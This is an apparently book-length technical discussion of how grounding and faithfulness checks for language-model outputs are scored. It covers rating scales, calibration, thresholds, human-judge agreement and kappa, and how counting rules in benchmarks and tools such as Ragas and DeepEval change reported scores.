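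Averaging raters' scores can hide disagreement between them. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the premise is that Babe Ruth's record of 60 home runs in a season stood until 1961, and the hypothesis is that he hit 60 home runs in his lifetime. The hypothesis is true if it means at least 60 and false if it means exactly 60. If half the raters chose 0.95 and half chose 0.05, the average would be 0.5, which doesn't reflect any rater's view.

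### Scores from 1 to 5

Judges often score whole outputs on a scale of 1 to 5. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested such a scale at the travel company Expedia. Their rubric, slightly shortened, is:

| Score | Content of the summary |
|---|---|
| 5 | The source verifies everything |
| 4 | The source verifies most of it, with one minor exception that would not harm the reader's experience |
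| 3 | More than one item is unverifiable, but none would harm the reader's experience |
| 2 | One or more items are inaccurate and unverifiable, and some or all would harm the reader's experience |
| 1 | Most or all of it is inaccurate, unverifiable and harmful to the reader's experience |

The scale combines the amount of unsupported content with its effect on the reader. A summary with nine sound claims and one harmful error scores 2, while one with seven sound claims and three harmless additions scores 3. A publisher may well want that order, but it means the scores can't be read as percentages. The rubric also has gaps. If claim 6 is harmless, a summary containing only that claim fits none of the levels, because it has just one item and nothing in it is verifiable.

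To test the judges, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o alter sentences from real outputs by changing or adding a fact. They expected a score of 5 for each original and 1 for each altered sentence. One altered sentence gave the correct price of a booking, then added that this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. A judge could reasonably give this sentence a 4 under the rubric, so some of the measured error may come from judges that followed their instructions.

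| Checker | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.79 |
| HHEM, Vectara's NLI-based classifier | 1.22 |
| HHEM, further trained on added facts | 0.56 |
| HHEM, further trained on changed and added facts | 0.51 |

Claude 3 Haiku did worse than always answering 1, which would have given an average error of 1.53. The fine-tuned classifiers beat GPT-4, but their training used artificial errors like those in the test, so they might not beat it on real errors.

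A second experiment used 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced more and more of the sentences with altered ones. These are GPT-4's average scores, next to a score that falls evenly with the share of sound sentences:

| Altered sentences | Changed facts | Added facts | Even fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 5.0 |
| 1 of 5 | 3.23 | 4.13 | 4.2 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.26 | 3.15 | 3.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.0 |

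When facts were added, the score roughly tracked the share of sound sentences. Changing one fact lowered the score about twice as much as adding one, which fits a rubric that penalises harm.

All these models are old, and newer judges should make fewer mistakes, but numbered scales still cause problems. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales while keeping the descriptions, so that a low number meant a good answer. A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same conclusions either way. The conclusions of all seven judges in the study changed to some degree, some much more than others. Anyone who relies on a numbered scale can run the same test on a sample.

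### Whether scores pick out partial support

A middling score may not indicate partial support. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, tested seven metrics on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations. Human judges had found full support in 6,616 pairs, partial support in 1,445 and none in 4,620. The table gives the ROC AUC of four of the metrics for each pair of support levels.

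| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.7% | 82.3% | 74.2% |
| BERTScore | 91.9% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| AlignScore | 91.0% | 81.4% | 70.5% |
| SummaC, learned weights | 85.3% | 78.7% | 62.6% |

AutoAIS, an NLI classifier with 11 billion parameters, was good at separating full support from no support but much weaker when one of the two levels was partial support. This is expected because NLI training data labels a half-supported claim as neutral, so the classifier never learns to score it at 0.5.

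BERTScore measures similarity of wording and was better at telling partial support from none, probably because a half-supported claim shares more words with its source than an unsupported one does. For the same reason, it was worse at telling partial support from full. No metric was best on every test, and a third kind, BARTScore, was best at ranking possible citations for a statement.

A check that needs to identify partial support should therefore ask for it by name or split the claim.

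### Calibration

A score is calibrated if about 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are in fact supported, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N claims into bands by score, and n_b is the number of claims in band b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in b − share supported in b|

Suppose half the claims have an average score of 0.9 and 80% of them are supported, while the other half have an average score of 0.3 and 10% are supported. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

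A well-calibrated check can still be useless. If 90% of all claims are grounded, a check that gives every claim 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell grounded claims from ungrounded ones. In *HalluScan* (2026), the detector with the lowest ECE, 0.083, had a ROC AUC of 53%, barely better than guessing. The NLI detector and the judge had ECEs of 0.37 and 0.39, so their scores were not reliable as probabilities.

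Other recent work has produced better-calibrated scores:

- *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a model trained to make calibrated decisions. Its ECE was between 0.066 and 0.116 on two collections of grounding data.
- *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses the share of checked claims that pass as a prediction of how often a model's claims are correct. The ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the model's own stated confidence. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples, lowered it to 0.060.
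- *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) corrects judges' scores from 1 to 5 using human scores. A simple linear correction was the better choice with 100 human-scored examples, and a more flexible method won with 1,500.

Calibration can fail when the share of supported claims changes. Suppose a score of 0.8 is accurate on test data in which half the claims are supported, so the odds of support at that score are 4 to 1. In real use, 90% of claims may be supported, which raises the odds before scoring from even to 9 to 1. If the checker scores supported and unsupported claims as it did before, the odds at 0.8 also rise ninefold, to 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. A team that calibrated on the balanced test data would in this case underestimate how likely real claims are to be supported.

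### Setting a threshold

To turn a score into a verdict, a check needs a threshold. With a calibrated score p, the right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If passing an unsupported claim costs a and flagging a supported one costs b, passing is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × a < p × b, or:

p > a / (a + b)

If passing an unsupported claim is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

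This formula does not work for uncalibrated scores. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) used an NLI classifier to compare sentences with their best-matching passages. The average p_e was 0.58 for grounded sentences and 0.26 for unsupported ones. An average of 0.58 means that at least 35% of the grounded sentences scored below 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected them.

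The alternative to a fixed threshold is to choose one using labelled examples. Laban and colleagues did this separately for each dataset, but a team without its own labelled data cannot. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a fixed threshold caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged were false alarms according to the human labels.

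*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) sets a threshold for whole answers with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Take n answers with labelled claims and note the highest score of any unsupported claim in each.
2. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest.
3. Use the number in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the acceptable failure rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
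4. In new answers, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold.

With 99 labelled answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th number. On average, at least 90% of new answers should then contain no unsupported claims, if the new questions resemble the old ones. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be calibrated. But an answer with no claims left counts as a success, so a poor checker can meet the target by deleting nearly everything.

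### When a label is more useful than a decimal

Claims 4, 5 and 6 might all get a p_e of about 0.05, although each needs a different correction. An editor can tell which correction to make from the labels "overstated", "partially supported" and "absent".

Turning labels into numbers can cause confusion because the same number can mean different things on different scales. The judge in *Nomad* (2026) returns 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. When the score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction (p_e − p_c), 0 usually means that the source doesn't address the claim, and −1 means that the source contradicts it. Someone who sees only a −1 from *Nomad* could easily mistake a claim the source doesn't mention for one it contradicts.

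Numerical scores are more useful than labels for deciding which claims a person should read first, or for changing a threshold without rerunning the check. A system can store the label together with the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction. If a claim is labeled "neutral" with probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), a reviewer can look for another source. If the probabilities are (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), the reviewer has reason to open the documents and see whether they disagree.

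## How far people and models agree on the labels

When two people label a claim differently, a grounding check can match only one of them, so its measured accuracy depends partly on how far people agree.

### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

Some disagreement comes from careless mistakes, which a larger panel can usually outvote. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of claims, the majority label from five annotators is wrong less than 1% of the time.

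People also disagree because they understand the claim or the task differently. Suppose 60% of people would accept, given the asthma report, that some of the participants were women, and 40% would reject it. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would reject the claim about 32% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. A panel of a hundred would nearly always accept it, but about 40 members would still reject it.

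*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports many cases of the second kind. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected about 50 ratings for each NLI pair, and disagreements often persisted as they added ratings and varied how much context the raters saw. ChaosNLI, which Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal released in 2020, contains 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from the caption dataset and the ten-genre dataset. They chose pairs on which earlier annotators had been divided, so ChaosNLI does not show how common such pairs are. Models at the time were almost perfect on pairs where the annotators largely agreed, and barely beat guessing where they were split. A model's score on an NLI benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many contested pairs the benchmark includes.

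### Faulty labels in fact-checking benchmarks

Benchmarks also contain labelling errors. Seo and colleagues re-examined 1,749 fact-checking examples and found that 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous. A perfect check would disagree with the benchmark on all the mislabelled examples and on some of the ambiguous ones, where the benchmark accepts only one of the defensible labels. If it matched the benchmark on half of the ambiguous examples, it would score about 89%. Near that level, a gap of two or three points between two checks is weak evidence that one is better.

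Seo and colleagues then corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained 8 to 12 points of macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. On the ambiguous examples alone, they scored between 7.5 and 27, far below random guessing.

Both results partly reflect how the researchers found the faulty examples. They re-read only examples on which a model had disagreed with the original label, so their corrections tended to bring the labels closer to the models' answers. The ambiguous set also consists only of examples that at least one model had "failed", so its very low scores are not good evidence that models handle ambiguity badly.

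### GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with people's on a larger scale, using answers from 45 systems in the 2024 TREC track. A human assessor and GPT-4o each labelled every answer sentence as having full, partial or no support in the first passage it cited, which was usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. The assessors labelled 6,742 sentences on 22 topics from scratch. For 4,165 sentences on 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

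Assessors working from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. The published label counts and matches imply this breakdown, in percentages of all sentences:

| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Assessor: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Assessor: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 |

When GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, GPT-4o chose the higher level of support 70% of the time. In the most common disagreement, which covered 15.1% of all sentences, GPT-4o called the sentence partially supported and the assessor called it unsupported.

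Some of the assessors' labels were wrong. One assessor found no support for a statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Thakur and colleagues noticed that assessors tended to miss facts in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to answer from memory. GPT-4o's mistakes included treating police and security specialists as the same, overlooking the end of a sentence, and choosing "partial" when the sentence and passage shared only a theme.

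Despite all this, the judge and the assessors ranked the competing systems in much the same order. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was above 0.79, so they put about 90% of pairs of systems in the same order. Random mistakes average out over many sentences, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every system does not change the ranking. The same judge could still be poor at deciding whether to delete a particular sentence.

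### Weighted kappa

The plain kappa for the table above is 0.33. It treats every disagreement as equally serious, although confusing full support with none is worse than confusing full with partial. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a weight w:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × share expected by chance)

A match has weight 0, and a disagreement between full and none has weight 1. A disagreement between neighbouring labels has weight 1/2 with linear weights and (1/2)² = 1/4 with quadratic weights.

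In the TREC data, neighbouring labels make up 36.6% of sentences and full against none makes up 7.4%. Chance would give 42.8% and 23.3%. With linear weights,

κ_w = 1 − (0.5 × 0.366 + 0.074) / (0.5 × 0.428 + 0.233) ≈ 0.43

Quadratic weights give a kappa of 0.51. All three calculations use the same labels, so a weighted kappa means little unless the paper states the weights.

Weighted kappa also requires ordered labels, such as full, partial and none. Entailment, contradiction and neutral have no such order. For a scheme that includes contradiction, plain kappa and a table of which labels annotators confused would be more informative.

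### Whether editing anchored the assessors

When assessors could see GPT-4o's labels, the match rose from 56% to 72%, and plain kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.57. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer. But the sentences in the two conditions came from different topics, so those shown with GPT-4o's labels may have been easier.

A different mix of labels cannot explain much of the rise. If assessors had accepted each of GPT-4o's labels as often as they matched it from scratch, the match on the second group would have been about 57%. What changed was how often they agreed with each label:

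| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, when editing |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The rise was by far the largest for partial support, while conflicts between full and no support stayed at 7% to 8% of all sentences. Assessors would produce this pattern if they corrected what they saw as glaring errors but left doubtful "partial" labels unchanged. Anchoring therefore seems likely, but the study cannot confirm it or rule it out. A better test would give the same sentences to both groups, or plant some wrong labels and count how many the editors left in place.

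Thakur and colleagues also had another person relabel 537 of the disagreements. When the original assessor had labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. When the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and changed it, the figures were 52% and 37%.

This is weaker evidence than Thakur and colleagues suggest that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The new labels came from one person, who chose full support for half of the disputed sentences. The original assessors had chosen no support for 47% of them, and GPT-4o had chosen partial support for about half. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o more often than either person did, but it used the same prompt and may make the same mistakes.

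The second person also labelled only disagreements, so nobody knows how often two assessors would agree across all the sentences. Without that rate, 56% could be a poor result for the judge or normal for the task.

### Later comparisons with people

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested the citation judge in a benchmark for systems that write scientific reports. They gave 15 researchers in AI and language processing a total of 80 claims, each with excerpts from the sources it cited. The researchers were to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it.

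The judge and the researchers agreed on full support 69% of the time. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 78%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. This imbalance implies that the judge put the share of fully supported claims about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers did. A report writer that scored 80% with this judge might score under 60% if people checked its claims.

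Agreement was higher, at 75%, on whether each individual citation supported its claim. This test is easier to pass, since a citation may support a claim without covering all of it.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AuthTrace*, tested judges on answers about essays by five Chinese writers. Each judge compared an answer with a list of reference claims and scored it from 0 to 3. The score measures correctness and completeness more than grounding. One person scored 200 answers independently. Agreement with human scores (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.71 for Qwen3.5, their main judge, and 0.68 for GPT-4o mini, which they tested on another 100 answers.

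They also checked the main judge's yes-or-no labels for whether a retrieved passage supplied the required evidence. Agreement was 91% on whether the retrieved text covered a piece of evidence and 88% on whether a retrieved passage was relevant to any of the required evidence. For these labels, though, the annotator reviewed the judge's verdicts and marked each one as agree or disagree. This resembles editing at TREC, so agreement may be higher than it would have been with independent labelling.

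### Why the figures differ

Agreement depends on which items the researchers choose. In a related task, Hwang and colleagues asked experts which of two reports they preferred, and found that agreement varied with how close the reports were in quality. With reports from six systems, the experts agreed with one another on 55% of comparisons and the model judge agreed with them on 52%. With only one strong system and one weak one, those figures rose to 73% and 84%. With only the two best systems, the judge's agreement with the experts fell to 43%. A grounding test with many near-copies and blatant inventions will similarly make a judge look better than it is.

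Badly written claims lower agreement too. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without Elicit's claims, agreement on full support rose from 69% to 75%, and on individual citations from 75% to 81%.

Another factor is how much text the reader has to search. The TREC assessors overlooked facts even in passages of under 1,000 characters, and facts are easier to miss in a long document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reading by having models attach short verbatim quotations to each claim in their answers to medical questions. The judge sees only the question, the claim and those quotations. This should make the label easier to assign, but the label then covers only whether the quotations support the claim. A claim can fail because the model chose too short a quotation, even though the rest of the guideline supports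 it.

Kappa also depends on how often each label occurs. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a judge and a person classified errors in machine-written bibliography entries. They agreed on 96.8% of the titles (kappa 0.54) and 81.5% of the page numbers (kappa 0.67). Nearly all the titles fell into one category, so chance would have produced about 93% agreement on them, compared with 43% on page numbers. Comparing studies by kappa alone can therefore mislead as much as comparing them by raw agreement.

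All these judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer judges should misread fewer passages, but they may not agree much more with people. Hwang and colleagues repeated their comparison of reports with six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges' agreement with the experts' preferences stayed between 52% and 57%, close to the experts' agreement with one another. Choosing between whole reports is more subjective than assigning support labels, so a stronger judge may improve agreement more on the labels.

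### Detectors on VeriGray

Researchers can use the VeriGray dataset to test many detectors on the same sentences. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* reports two kinds of test. The first leaves out sentences that are out-dependent, ambiguous or without facts, then merges the remaining labels into faithful and unfaithful. The second leaves out only the sentences without facts and uses the ranking loss explained below as its measure.

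| Detector | Balanced accuracy | F1 for unfaithful sentences | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 73.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 70.4% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1% | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| InFusE | 46.8% | 20.9% | 52.1% |

GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models acted as judges, using a prompt that defined the labels. Lynx and MiniCheck are language models fine-tuned to detect unsupported text, and InFusE applies an NLI classifier to retrieved parts of the document. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so InFusE was not useful here.

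Detectors with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 caught only 21% of the unfaithful sentences, but 90% of its flags were correct. MiniCheck caught slightly more, 26%, but only 55% of its flags were correct. An editor with little time might prefer DeepSeek-V3, but neither would be safe as the only check on a medical summary.

GPT-5's lead may be a little inflated. It was one of the five models that flagged possible labelling errors for the annotators to review, so some corrections may have changed the labels to match its own.

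The first test also leaves out the sentences that the dataset was built to study. When the judges had to choose among all the labels, each found few of the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences. They mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as supported, much as GPT-4o often did in Qi and colleagues' test of added facts. Such a judge would label claim 3, that the asthma trial took place in England, as supported by the source alone.

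Giving GPT-5 web pages made its "out-dependent" labels correct more often, but the model did not find more of the sentences that deserved the label. Annotators had collected these pages while labelling this class, so a detector that had to search the open web would probably gain less. The very low recall for ambiguous sentences is harder to interpret because fewer than 1% of sentences have that label.

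### Ranking loss

The ranking loss tests whether a detector puts sentences in the right order. From lowest to highest, the order is contradicting, fabricated, ambiguous, out-dependent, implicitly supported and explicitly supported. Let P be the set of all pairs (i, j) in which sentence i has a higher label than sentence j, and let f be the detector's verdict, with "faithful" above "unfaithful". Then:

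L = (1 / |P|) × Σ ( [f(i) < f(j)] + ½ [f(i) = f(j)] )

The sum runs over all pairs in P, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Claim 2, that more than 200 people took part, is implicitly supported and ranks above claim 3, which is out-dependent. On this pair, a detector loses no points if it passes claim 2 and flags claim 3, half a point if it gives both the same verdict, and a full point if it flags only claim 2. A detector that gives every sentence the same verdict has a loss of exactly 50%.

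A loss of zero means a perfect ranking. A yes-no detector cannot reach zero because it has only two verdicts for six labels, so it must produce ties. The unavoidable loss can be calculated from the dataset's label shares. At those shares, 99 sentences would consist of 61 explicitly supported, 13 implicitly supported, 9 out-dependent, 1 ambiguous, 12 fabricated and 3 contradicting. These sentences form 2,838 pairs with different labels.

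A detector that passes every supported sentence and flags all the others would tie 61 × 13 = 793 pairs among the supported sentences and 195 pairs among the rest. Its loss would be 0.5 × 988 / 2,838, or about 17%. GPT-5's 32% is therefore closer to the best possible result for this kind of detector than it appears.

The measure also favors detectors that are too strict. A detector that passed only the explicitly supported sentences would tie 520 pairs, for a loss of about 9%. It would reject claim 2 and every other correct inference, yet score better than the detector that perfectly separates supported sentences from the rest.

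A fairer comparison would keep the order of the labels in the detector's output. The prompted judges chose among all the labels, but the researchers merged their answers into two verdicts before computing the loss. Scoring the original answers would penalise a judge only for distinctions it failed to make.

### Whether finer labels cost reliability

Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, because two labels that matched before the merger still match after it. Finer schemes will therefore nearly always look less reliable on that measure. A more useful test is whether two readers can draw a particular distinction better than chance. The TREC table makes this possible for each pair of labels, counting only sentences to which both GPT-4o and the assessor gave one of the two:

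| Labels compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Full or none | 86% | 0.68 |
| Full or partial | 69% | 0.32 |
| Partial or none | 59% | 0.24 |

The extreme labels are fairly reliable, but agreement is weak on where the middle label begins and ends. The middle label, partial support, was involved in 83% of disagreements, compared with 65% expected by chance. Wu and colleagues found that most disputes over answers concerned the middle scores, 1 and 2. Agreement in FaithBench also fell when the comparison included its borderline labels.

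Without the middle label, doubtful claims have to count as either supported or unsupported. In the TREC data, merging partial support with no support raises agreement from 56% to 74% and kappa from 0.33 to 0.47. Merging it with full support raises agreement to 75% but kappa only to 0.37, because both readers put most sentences in the merged category and would often match by chance.

The choice of cutoff between correct and incorrect answers matters for the same reason. Wu and colleagues describe this two-way distinction as more robust, with 82% agreement. But they count scores of 2 and 3 as correct, which puts the cutoff at the disputed boundary between 1 and 2 and keeps every disagreement between those two scores.

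Confusing two adjacent labels distorts a model's score more when many of its claims lie near the boundary between them. In Zhang and colleagues' medical test, the judge labeled 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims fully supported and 61% partially supported. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 76% and 23%. If the judge wrongly raised a tenth of the partial labels to full, the share of fully supported claims would rise by six points for Claude Opus 5 and about two for GPT-5.4. The same error rate for both models would therefore narrow the gap between them from 39 points to about 35.

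A middle label is still worth collecting if it leads to a different repair, as partial support does. Its weak reliability is a reason to have two people label those claims independently and to keep both answers. When the two labels differ, knowing that they differ may be more useful to an editor than either label alone.

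## Which relations count as grounded

A faithfulness score adds up labels, so somebody has to decide which labels count in the output's favour. A counting rule makes that decision by giving each label a weight between 0 and 1. For an output with n claims, the score is

S = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

where wᵢ is the weight of the label on claim i. Two teams can agree on every label and still report very different scores because they chose different weights.

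### Scoring the asthma claims

Claims 1 and 8 restate the asthma report, and claim 2 (more than 200 people took part) follows by arithmetic. Claim 3 follows only if we add the fact that Leeds is in England. Claim 4 drops the word "may", and claim 5 adds an unsupported funder to a correct enrolment figure. The report doesn't mention the tablet in claim 6, and it contradicts claim 7. The last column gives the score if a splitter turns claim 5 into two claims.

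| Counting rule | Claims that earn credit | Score | Claim 5 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit support only | 1, 8 | 2/8 (25%) | 3/9 (33%) |
| Anything the source entails | 1, 2, 8 | 3/8 (38%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| Entailment or outside-knowledge support | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 4/8 (50%) | 5/9 (56%) |
| Entailment, with half credit for claims 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 8, and half each for 4 and 5 | 4/8 (50%) | 4.5/9 (50%) |
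| Entailment, with full credit for claims 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 5/9 (56%) |
| Anything not contradicted | All except 7 | 7/8 (88%) | 8/9 (89%) |

The strictest and loosest rules give the same text scores more than 60 points apart. Two of the rules give it 50%, but they credit different claims. One counts the claim that the trial took place in England as grounded, while the other gives half a point to a claim about a benefit that the trial never measured.

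Half credit makes some sense for claim 5, because the source supports half of it. For claim 4, half credit is arbitrary, because the source supports only a weaker claim and the definitions don't set how much credit that should get.

Splitting claim 5 raises the score under the strict rules. It lowers the score under the rule that gave the whole sentence full credit, because the claim about the funder is now scored separately and fails.

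### How far the rule moves real scores

The asthma claims are an artificial set with one or two of each kind. Real outputs contain mostly entailed claims, so their pass rate depends less on which relations count as grounded, but it still varies widely. In VeriGray, the set of labelled summaries from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, 61% of sentences would pass if only explicit support counted, and 74% if all entailment counted. Also accepting claims supported with the help of outside knowledge would raise the figure to 83%, and failing only contradictions would raise it to about 95%.

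If a scheme has a middle label, how that label is counted matters just as much. The next table applies three rules to figures for the sentences that assessors labelled from scratch in Thakur and colleagues' TREC data and for the medical answers in *Verifiable by Construction*, both described earlier.

| Labels | Full support only | Half credit for partial | Partial counts as full |
|---|---|---|---|
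| TREC sentences, human assessors | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| TREC sentences, GPT-4o | 46% | 64% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, medical claims | 37% | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4, medical claims | 76% | 88% | 99% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 5 by 39 points under the strict rule, but the two are level under the lenient rule because almost everything either model wrote had at least partial support. The lenient rule also widens the gap between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors from 5 points to 17, because it gives full marks to sentences labeled "partial", and GPT-4o often chose that label where the assessors found no support.

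Readers can undo any of these choices if a paper gives the number of claims with each label. From a single percentage they cannot.

### Averaging claims or failing the whole answer

All these scores are averages over claims. The alternative is to fail an answer if any claim in it fails, and this can change which system looks better.

Suppose two systems each write 100 answers of ten claims, and 50 of each system's 1,000 claims are ungrounded. The first system's ungrounded claims fill five whole answers, while the second's appear one each in 50 answers. Both systems average 95% grounded claims per answer, but under the stricter rule, which requires every claim in an answer to be grounded, the first scores 95% and the second 50%. A reader might well prefer the first system, since five entirely ungrounded answers are easier to notice than 50 answers with one ungrounded claim each.

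Padding an answer also raises its average score. An answer with one sound claim and one invented claim scores 50%, and adding eight sentences copied from the source lifts it to 90%. Padding doesn't help under the stricter rule, which fails an answer for a single ungrounded claim. However, under that rule, one false alarm by the judge is enough to fail a long answer.

The stricter rule still requires deciding which labels fail. An answer made of all eight asthma claims fails under every rule in the first table because of claim 7. Without claim 7, the answer passes if only contradictions count as failures, but it still fails under every rule that requires entailment.

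A score for several answers can be averaged by claim or by answer, and papers don't always make clear which they used. If one answer has nine grounded claims and another has a single ungrounded claim, pooling the ten claims gives 90%, while scoring each answer and then averaging gives 50%.

None of these methods scores an answer on its usefulness. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) concede in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model could avoid hallucination by copying the article. A model could also avoid ungrounded claims by refusing to answer. Vectara's original leaderboard therefore tracks responses of five words or fewer separately, and its newer one counts a failed attempt at a summary as a hallucination.

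### The rules inside evaluation tools

Ragas and DeepEval, two open-source toolkits for testing RAG systems, both offer a metric called faithfulness. In Ragas, it is the share of an answer's claims that can be inferred from the retrieved text. In DeepEval's 2025 documentation, a claim passes as long as it does not contradict the retrieved text. With perfect labelling and no splitting, the eight asthma claims would score 3/8 in Ragas, or 4/8 if the judge accepted the claim about England, and 7/8 in DeepEval. A team that switched from Ragas to DeepEval could more than double its score without changing its product.

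FACTS Grounding, the benchmark from Jacovi and colleagues, passes or fails each response as a whole. In one of its judge prompts, the judge model labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, such as a greeting. One unsupported or contradictory sentence is enough to fail the response, so the difference between those two labels doesn't affect the score.

OpenAI Evals, a library for testing models, has a fact-checking template that compares an answer with an expert's answer instead of a source. The judge decides whether the answer is a subset of the expert's, a superset of it, the same in every detail, in disagreement with it, or different only in ways that don't affect the facts. If the expert wrote that 240 adults with mild asthma took part, "240 adults took part" is a subset, and a grounding check would pass it if the expert's answer were the source.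 An answer that repeats the expert's statement and adds that the drug's maker paid for the trial is a superset, which the same check would fail. The superset option covers both useful true details and inventions that don't conflict with the expert's answer, so a team that counts every superset as correct is using the "not contradicted" rule.

Vectara's newer leaderboard uses FaithJudge, which judges a new summary after receiving other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. These summaries come from FaithBench, whose annotators called each hallucination unwanted, benign or questionable. Tamber and colleagues gave every summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators chose, which made 396 of the 750 summaries unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent. The hallucination rate is 53% if only unwanted hallucinations count, 62%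 if questionable ones count too, and 73% if benign ones also count.

One paper tested detectors only on the FaithBench summaries labeled unwanted or consistent. The original FaithBench evaluation used all 750 summaries, grouping benign with consistent and questionable with unwanted. The two papers' accuracy figures are therefore not comparable, although both draw on the same set of summaries.

Partial support earns full credit when Lin and colleagues count supported citations, so claim 4 would pass.

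A program can also enforce part of the rule after the judge has answered. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a "supported" verdict stands only if the judge found at least one supporting passage with a confidence of 0.6 or more and reported that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This should correct the verdict when the judge detects the missing funder in claim 5 but accepts the claim anyway. It won't help if the judge misses the funder, because the program relies on the judge's report of coverage.

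### When the reference is only a few words long

Requiring entailment can give badly wrong results when the reference text is very short. Many question-answering benchmarks supply only a name or a date as the reference answer, and a model's full-sentence reply will nearly always contain information that the reference doesn't.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for calling an answer a hallucination. R is the reference and c is any claim in the answer.

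- *Reference faithfulness:* the answer is a hallucination if R ⊭ c for at least one claim.
- *Factual correctness:* the answer is a hallucination if, for at least one claim, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

The two criteria disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference for the capital of France is just "Paris", an answer that also correctly names the city's river fails the first criterion but passes the second, factual correctness. "Paris, founded in 1887" fails both, but it would pass the "not contradicted" rule because the reference contains no founding date. Factual correctness is therefore stricter than that rule, and someone has to check the added details against facts outside the reference.

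Three small open models each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, giving 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and consulting outside sources when it was not enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.81.

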